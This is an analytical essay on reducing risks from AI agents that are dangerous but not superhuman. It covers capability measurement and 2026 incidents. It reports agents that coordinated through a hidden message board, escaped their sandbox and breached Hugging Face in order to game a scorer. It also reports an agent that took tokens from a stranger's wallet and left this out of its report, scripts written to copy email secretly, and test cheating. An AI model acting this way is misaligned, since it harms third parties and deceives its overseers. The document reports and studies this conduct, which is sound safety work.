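# Mitigating the risks of AI agents that are dangerous but not yet superhuman

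## What counts as an agent, a dangerous capability and superhuman ability

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with little step-by-step human direction. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of it. Such a model can only write text until developers connect it to tools, which are programs that carry out the instructions it writes. Tools can let it browse the web, run commands on a computer, send email or use a company's database. A person sets the goal. The model writes an instruction, a tool carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next instruction. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. For example, a chatbot that can only explain how to book a flight becomes an agent when it is given a browser and a credit card number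 so that it can book the flight itself.

The line between agents and other AI systems is blurry because "little" direction is a matter of degree. A coding assistant that asks before every change gets a lot of direction, while one that works through the night on its own gets very little. A person normally decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer, but an agent often acts without anyone checking first.

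A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if a person misused it or an agent used it without authorization. The standard example is skill at breaking into computer networks, and another is giving practical help with biological weapons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind looks for such abilities. Its researchers assemble tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, decide what score would make misuse plausible, and run the model on the tasks. This procedure doesn't require comparing the model with the best human. A system can have a dangerous capability while being mediocre at most things, and being the best in the world at something harmless, such as chess, doesn't give it one.

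### Capability, inclination, access and opportunity

An agent's capability leads to harm only in combination with inclination, access and opportunity. For an agent that maintains a hospital's software, capability is what it can do at its best, such as finding a flaw in the patient-record system and writing code that exploits it. Inclination is how readily it does so, which depends on its training and on who is giving it instructions. Access is the accounts, networks, passwords and money within its reach. Opportunity is the circumstances at the time, such as an unpatched server, a missing backup or a night when no one reads the logs. If any one of these four is missing, the records are safe from this agent, at least for that night.

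The developer shapes capability and inclination through training, the hospital grants access, and opportunity depends largely on outsiders such as the vendor that ships the patch. Capability and inclination also require different evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks over ten business days. It stated that its summary did not assess whether the model had any particular alignment properties, which roughly means whether it behaves as its developers intend. A high score on such tasks would show what the model can do, but not what it tends to do.

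It is tempting to turn the four into probabilities and multiply them. Write C for capability, I for inclination, A for access and O for opportunity. If harm requires all four, then

P(harm) = P(C) × P(I | C) × P(A | C, I) × P(O | C, I, A),

where the bar means "given". The equation always holds in this form. People go wrong when they drop the conditions and multiply four separate estimates, because that assumes a more skilled agent is no likelier to gain access that nobody meant to give it, or to find an opening that others missed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a slightly different list (capability, autonomy, access and persistence among others) and warn against any universal multiplication for a further reason: the factors matter differently along different routes to harm. A person with bad intentions can do severe damage through a system that has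 hardly any autonomy.

### Misuse, unauthorized action and error

Misuse is harm that an AI system causes because a person directs it to. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. It is also misuse when an agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, since a person still chose the harm.

An unauthorized action is a significant action that exceeds an agent's permitted scope and that no operator or attacker told it to take. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, although nobody had told them to attack it. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR's investigation that August.

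Agents can also cause harm through ordinary error. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a line needs maintenance, sends current down it, and burns it out. The agent was doing its job within its permissions, but did it badly. Shah and colleagues expect normal safety engineering, such as testing and staged rollout, to deal with most mistakes, and they think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment.

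They use "misalignment" for cases where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and they concede in a footnote that this relies on a very expansive notion of what it means for a system to know something. The idea of an unauthorized action avoids that problem, because an investigator can compare the agent's instructions and permissions with its logs without a theory of what the model knew. But this works only if somebody settled the permissions beforehand. Suppose an operator tells an agent to free up disk space and it deletes the only copy of an archive. If the operator never said which files were off limits, reasonable people will disagree about whether this was an unauthorized action or an error, and they won't be able to resolve the disagreement by checking the logs.

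The categories can also overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. They add another category, structural risks, for harms that arise from interactions among many people, organizations and systems, and that changing any single one would not have prevented.

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

To call a system superhuman is to compare it with people, and writers disagree about which people and which tasks.

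In its weakest sense, "superhuman" describes ability in a single task or field. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades. Shah and colleagues say that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has an intuitive understanding of proteins far above any human's. Superhuman ability of this kind is not new and is mostly harmless.

Google DeepMind's levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI) offer a broader standard. AGI is a loose term for AI with wide-ranging ability at a human level or above. Shah and colleagues plan for level 4 of this scale, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. Level 4, "Exceptional AGI", is a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. That is a high bar, but it isn't strictly superhuman. In a profession of 100,000 people, about 1,000 would be as good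 as or better than a system at the 99th percentile. However, Shah and colleagues also point out that merely automating present human abilities, and running them at much larger scale and speed, could produce results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish.

The strongest general standard for superhuman ability is being better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. This is the natural meaning of "superhuman" when no task or field is specified, and it is close to what researchers call superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* gives the scientific meaning as superiority in every conceivable task, which is a higher standard, and judges the latest models to be nowhere near it. "Nearly all" is more useful because a machine that outperformed everyone at science, law, engineering and persuasion would hardly be safer for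 being worse than some people at poetry.

Finally, a system is strategically superhuman if it can outplan and outmaneuver humanity in a conflict, whatever its skill elsewhere. Its opponents are states, armies and companies, with their money, staff and allies, rather than the best individual, and the relevant skills are those of generals, statesmen and chief executives. This meaning depends on access as well as capability, since a brilliant planner inside a simulation with no link to the outside has no strategic power. The standard also rises as people equip themselves with better AI, so in principle a very powerful system might never meet it. The usual reply is that an AI agent could use most of the same tools, so people can't count on staying ahead that way.

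Systems need not meet these definitions in a fixed order. A system could become strategically superhuman while remaining poor at, say, organic chemistry. People could also lose control of a system before it meets any of the broader definitions. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that more limited systems can already create difficult control problems when people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

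### Superb at mathematics, unreliable at research

A system that exceeds experts in mathematics but cannot reliably run an open-ended research project is hard to classify under any of these definitions. At least one real system has the research limitation.

OpenAI specialists said the key ideas behind two of the company's recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, still came mostly from people, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Researchers in safety and post-training, the stage that shapes how a trained model behaves, credited people with all the main ideas, though models helped carry them out.

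The division was less clear in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Specialists there had worked out some solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. All these people were judging their own share of the credit, so their accounts call for some caution.

A system that excels at mathematics but falters at research may be superhuman by some definitions and not by others. It has at least a serious claim to being superhuman at solving hard mathematics problems with definite answers. Whether it meets Google DeepMind's standard depends on which tasks make up the "wide range", and the one-line definition does not list them. It is clearly not better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, since running a research project is a large part of that work. A mathematics score is weak evidence of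 whether it is strategically superhuman, though a system that can't steer a research project to a sound result is unlikely to be able to outmaneuver governments. Whether it meets any of these definitions does not show whether it can break into a hospital's computer systems.

A mathematics problem in a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, has a precise statement and a checkable answer. Open-ended research requires deciding which questions are worth asking and noticing when an experiment has shown nothing. This difference between well-defined and open-ended work appears in nearly all current measurements.

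### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known attempt to put agents on a human scale is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define the 50% horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of this form for each model:

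p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, t must shrink to h divided by 4^(1/β), so with β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A twelve-hour horizon therefore means a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person twelve hours, not that the agent can work unattended for twelve hours, let alone reliably. The tasks also all come from software engineering, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* stresses, but many readers of the graph extend it to office work in general.

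Horizons have grown faster than even close observers expected. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra had forecast about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about twelve hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take that number literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the collection contains few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone. METR's chart later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR describes any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

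Cheating has also made capability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated attempts to score well by means that the tasks disallowed. METR detected such cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The score therefore depended on the model's inclination to cheat as well as its capability. The difficulty of measurement also appears in the title of METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

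### Real work inside the laboratories

Companies that build these models have begun to publish how agents do on their own staff's tasks, which makes a useful check on the benchmarks. OpenAI's November figures appear in the Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. By type of work the spread was much wider:

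| Type of task at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Performance fell by 11 percentage points between the shorter tasks and ones twice as long, but differed by 54 points between the best and worst types of work. Task length may explain some of that larger gap if the harder types also take longer. Even so, for an agent in a real workplace, it seems better to ask first what kind of task it can do, rather than how long a task. OpenAI's staff still thought they were better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one researcher doubted that this would last.

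Ramez Naam draws a harsher conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. By his calculation, agents with an 80% success rate manage real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure has already been adjusted upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates of METR's time horizons converted from a general capability index are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. Part of the gap arises because METR uses the times of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular code might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam's other claim, that progress on real tasks is slow, is weaker because, as OpenAI cautions, its employees may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over as the models improved.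 If they now hand over harder ones, the success rate understates the gain.

From August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's researchers used its models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also concluded that the models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the speedup. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might overstate the real improvement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi takes the report as grim news and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. Outsiders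 can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

Naam and METR can both be right, because ability on well-defined tasks is rising fast while ability on untidy work is rising from a much lower level. An employer will care most about the second fact. Low reliability is less reassuring when the concern is harm, since someone who wants to cause damage can often try again. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

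### "Super Intelligence" as an official American term

President Trump complicated the vocabulary on September 29, 2026, when he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" (the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term exactly the scope that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. The statute, available from GovInfo, the government's publishing service, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set, a definition broad enough that it plausibly includes spam filters.

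So the term is a label, not a finding about ability. The order praises today's systems but cites no test and sets no performance threshold. In a White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the administration justifies the change by arguing that "artificial" suggests mere imitation and that the new name conveys what the technology can do.

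Arnold & Porter's legal analysis *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changes no statute and places no obligation on private parties. The order does require the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition within 60 days, but only Congress could enact it. In late November, Trump announced that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, but he did not explain for whom or how, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. Agencies including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes much of the federal guidance on AI, have already begun to change their wording. In American government documents from this period, "super intelligence" is best read as AI of any kind, including the agents that fail three times in four at writing code for OpenAI's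 own systems.

Those agents are far from superhuman, and some have already broken into other organizations' computers. Should people reduce the risks from such agents now, before superhuman systems exist? Which safeguards work at this stage, and why? What happens when developers trust their safety arguments more than the evidence warrants?

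## What agents did without authorization in 2026

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Both took a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

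OpenAI wanted to know the most the models could do, so it had switched off the classifiers that its public products use to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. The agents also ran without the products' standing instructions to stay within bounds or the separate model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

Two detailed accounts of what followed came out on August 26. One was an incident report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was based on six days at OpenAI's offices, where the three researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They took no payment for the assessment, but OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove non-public information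 from their report.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal OpenAI service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. These agents included the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

Three hours after the first message on the improvised message board, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. One agent with a large budget for its task handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents delegated parts of the work further. On July 10, an agent obtained login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data, and hundreds of other agents stopped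 their own work to join in. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several of its computing clusters.

By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's forensic timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists only five customer datasets among the content the agents accessed, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related test. The company found no tampering with its public models. The agents accessed few customer datasets because of what they were looking for, and the same credentials would have been very useful to an ordinary thief.

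The attack faded partly by luck. Around 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them unexpectedly. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack yet, so this can't have been a response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Who noticed, and when

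Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its AI-assisted monitoring connected the suspicious signals. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model or its owner. Its staff had first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

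On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI staff traced an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems to an ExploitGym run. In the few hours before they began to stop the test, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's stores. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

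OpenAI took nine days after the first theft of private data to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

OpenAI also had warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The first came on May 8, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to break through to the internet. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note for any agent that might have it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By May 26 agents were reaching the internet without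 permission, and an OpenAI team saw some of this.

On June 27, a security alert led responders to agents that were using a message board during a test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the internal service, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were back on the internet about three hours after the first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined.

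OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board meant, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff had fixed particular flaws, but the agents still tended to look for new ones.

### Reconciling the dates

The published accounts start the incident on different days because they are dating different things.

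| Date in 2026 | What happened | Why the date matters |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents | Start of the message boards in OpenAI's account |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of an internal OpenAI service | Start of the period open to Wijk and colleagues |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | Start of nearly all the data they reviewed |
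| July 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board | Start of the main events in OpenAI's account |
| July 9 | First of about 17,600 recovered actions | Start of Hugging Face's forensic timeline |
| July 11 | Agents first extract private data from a Hugging Face server | Start of the breach itself |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks the agents out | End of the outside investigation's period |
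| July 19–20 | OpenAI gets an alert and then makes the connection | Start of OpenAI's response |

Hugging Face's timeline begins two days before the breach because the company recovered logs from an outside computer that the agents had taken over beforehand. OpenAI dates the message board to 16:01 UTC on July 8, while Wijk and colleagues date it to about 23:00. Wijk and colleagues also write that the agent behind the board had discovered seven hours earlier that it could make entries there, so OpenAI is probably dating the first entry, and Wijk and colleagues the first message meant for another agent. Both accounts put the first commands on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 on July 11.

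### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer they expected to check their work. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. However, they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and had concluded that the scorer would inspect the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hugging Face instead inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's explanation is similar.

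As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer the agents feared did not exist. OpenAI's test did not check the records, and the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

The outside investigators' explanation deserves more weight than Hugging Face's because they could read the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to rely mostly on the agents' actions. Their explanation is still uncertain. A model's written reasoning may not fully reveal what caused its behavior. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyze them. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. But on either account, the agents were trying to get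 a passing score, and the damage to Hugging Face was a side effect.

Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Per task, that is

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning also joined the board more often. An agent that can't succeed honestly and has days to keep trying will eventually try a lot of other things.

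When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent was supposed to rebuild a hidden program from the program's behavior. Instead, the agent obtained the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behavior more likely.

The agents also influenced one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the message board during the main phase of the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group. Many were carrying out assignments, but these came from other agents, so the attack still counts as unauthorized.

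### Other breaches, a stranger's wallet and some unsent email

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, in cases going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. If a test's setup points an agent at a real company instead of a mock one, the agent can do harm while following its instructions, and the case then looks more like an error by the people who built the test.

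In a case from June 26, the agent more clearly exceeded its permissions. Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ* describes an OpenAI research model that had to update a cryptocurrency trading app and deploy it on a test network, where the tokens have no cash value. When it couldn't get tokens from the free services, it used some from a stranger's wallet. In its reasoning, it had considered whether this was ethical and decided that the wallet looked abandoned and the tokens were worthless. Its final report didn't mention the wallet.

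The agent judged that the harm was small and took that as permission. The loss was trivial, but the same reasoning would cause problems in other settings. OpenAI learned of the episode only on September 25, after it extended its monitoring to older records.

By then, OpenAI had begun publishing reports on individual incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six, which OpenAI released in September under a new disclosure framework. A later report, from November 18, concerns an agent that was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. According to *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (KIberblick, 2026), the agent prepared scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized address.

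On October 17, during the training of an internal research model, an agent's working memory filled up and a summary replaced the earlier part of its record, as is routine in long tasks. The summary was accurate, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that no one had mentioned. It assumed that a colleague had reset the system and started building a replacement. OpenAI's automated monitoring found the resulting scripts, which never ran, and no email was sent. The scripts would have been very useful to an attacker, but the agent appears to have lost track of its job rather than pursued a plan of its own, so the case is hard to classify as either an unauthorized action or an error.

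California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the safety of its testing, and the case materials mention at least 80 cyber incidents, according to Inc. Russia. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has notified dozens of organizations of intrusions by its agents, that some cases involved employees' personal data, and that most never became public. The complaint also refers to incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. These are allegations, and OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. It argues that every major developer faces such risks and that the suit singles it out. In August, Schneier had asked why no one was prosecuting OpenAI under the federal computer crime law, and compared the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet.

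### Two British experiments

To measure how often agents exceed their limits, researchers have to run them repeatedly under known conditions and count the violations, because incidents discovered by chance can't be used to estimate a rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done this in two studies.

AISI ran agents 122 times with live internet access. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, or 8.2% of the total (95% confidence interval about 4.5% to 14%, if the runs were independent). Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, which overstates the share of runs affected because agents that overstepped once in a run often did so again. The 8.2% covers runs with any unsanctioned action, which can include actions that do little harm, so it is not a rate of serious attacks.

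In the other study, which was entirely simulated, AISI tested whether agents would attack targets outside their assignment without being asked, by compromising software or services the targets relied on (a supply-chain attack). A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers were off for the Astra runs.

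It is tempting to read these figures as evidence that the newer model is nearly five times as willing to attack. But they are rates of completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as inclination:

P(completes) = P(attempts) × P(completes | attempts).

If both models had attempted the attack in 30% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in about 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, and skill would explain the whole difference. The newer model might instead have tried more often. The distinction matters a lot to a developer trying to fix the problem through training, but it may not matter to someone deciding how much access to give the agent, because the risk has risen either way. A simulation also doesn't show whether a model would act the same way against real targets, especially if it can tell it is being tested.

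### Causes, harm and delay

The main cases differ in what went wrong and in how long it took anyone to find out.

| Case | Main cause | Known harm | Until the developer knew | Until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Weak isolation, and agents that exceeded their scope | Stolen credentials and code, five customer datasets accessed | 9 days from the first data theft | 5 days (from Hugging Face), 10 days (from OpenAI) |
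| Anthropic's tests | Misconfiguration | Three organizations breached, malicious package on 15 systems | At most four months | Three to four months for the earliest case |
| Test-network wallet | Agent exceeded its scope | Fees in worthless tokens | 91 days | At least 91 days |
| Email-copying scripts | Agent lost track of its task | None | At most 32 days | 32 days |

Weak isolation and misconfiguration give an agent unintended access, and better engineering can correct them even if the agent's inclinations stay the same. An agent that exceeds its scope has a bad inclination, which it would still have in a well-built sandbox. The Hugging Face attack required both unintended access and a bad inclination. That is one reason it did so much more damage than the wallet case, in which an agent with similar inclinations found only play money.

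The delays also depended on the victim. Hugging Face had a security team and an obvious reason to investigate, and it caught the intrusion within about two days. Whoever owned the wallet had lost nothing worth noticing. When an agent does little harm, no outsider complains, so the developer can learn about it only through monitoring. Small cases are therefore likely to go undetected longest, although they may be the most common and would give the earliest warning of a bad tendency.

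### Why the incidents can't be turned into a rate

A count of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of runs. Eighty incidents in 10,000 runs would be a rate of 0.8%, which is alarming for a system that works all day, but in ten million runs the rate would be 0.0008%. The cases above have no common denominator, and a pooled rate would not mean much anyway, because developers run their agents on very different tasks and for very different lengths of time.

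Even the number of incidents is uncertain. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, as one for each organization whose systems the agents entered, or as one for each of the 700 agents. Counting by agent would distort statistics the most, because the agents recruited one another and so were far from independent. The count also rises when developers monitor more. OpenAI found the wallet case because it had extended its monitoring, so a growing list of incidents could reflect better detection, worse behavior or both.

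Most of what the public knows comes from companies that chose to disclose it. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes the results will look more dangerous than one that does neither, so ranking developers by their known incidents is risky. Outside investigators also depend on the terms they can negotiate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the root causes. Both questions were outside the agreed scope of the August investigation.

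Finally, most of these cases occurred in testing or training, often with protections off. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its public coding product could cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. If that result holds, the July attack is a poor guide to how often the company's products misbehave for customers. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself and designed them around a known failure. Hugging Face was also neither a customer nor a participant in the test that led to the attack, and its protection depended on safeguards that OpenAI had chosen to leave out.

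## The argument for acting before systems are superhuman

The case for reducing these risks now, before anyone builds a superhuman system, has four premises:

1. AI agents below the superhuman level can already cause severe harm.
2. Safeguards take time to build, so people who wait for clear evidence of danger will be late.
3. These agents help build their successors, so a compromised agent can spoil later safety work.
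4. The expected benefit of acting now exceeds the cost.

The argument can hold without some of its premises. Agents' role in building more powerful systems would be a reason for care even if they could do little direct harm, and an agent that can cripple a hospital's network would be dangerous even if developers stopped using agents for research. But the argument always needs the premise that the benefits of reducing the risk outweigh the downsides, which may not be true even when the danger is real.

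### Taking over a company's network

The best evidence that agents can already cause severe harm comes from computer security. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

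AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval), so the difference between the two models could be chance. But several agents can do this at least some of the time, which is all the argument requires.

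AISI made the task easier than a real attack in some ways. It gave the agents a foothold inside the network, had no one defend it, and didn't penalize the agents for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Because AISI told the agents to attack, its results show what a person could do by misusing such an agent. The incidents of 2026 show that agents sometimes also attack without being told to.

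Other tests suggest that agents are still clumsy attackers. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of realistic practice networks published in June, leading systems completed a fair share of attack tasks, but they missed hidden weaknesses and lost their way in long attacks, and their results varied a lot from run to run. They also left warning signs when the networks had defenses.

Newer models have weakened that reassurance. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 (15%). OpenAI benefits when its models look impressive, but it had less reason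 to exaggerate an ability that obliged it to add protections.

The ability is also spreading beyond the leading models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32-step network on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the strongest closed models. With a one-in-ten success rate, a gang that attacked 100 similar networks would expect to take over about ten.

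### The biology trial with 153 novices

Biological weapons could kill far more people than a network attack, but the evidence that AI helps novices make them is much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, which ended in August 2025. The participants worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time with safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

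The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

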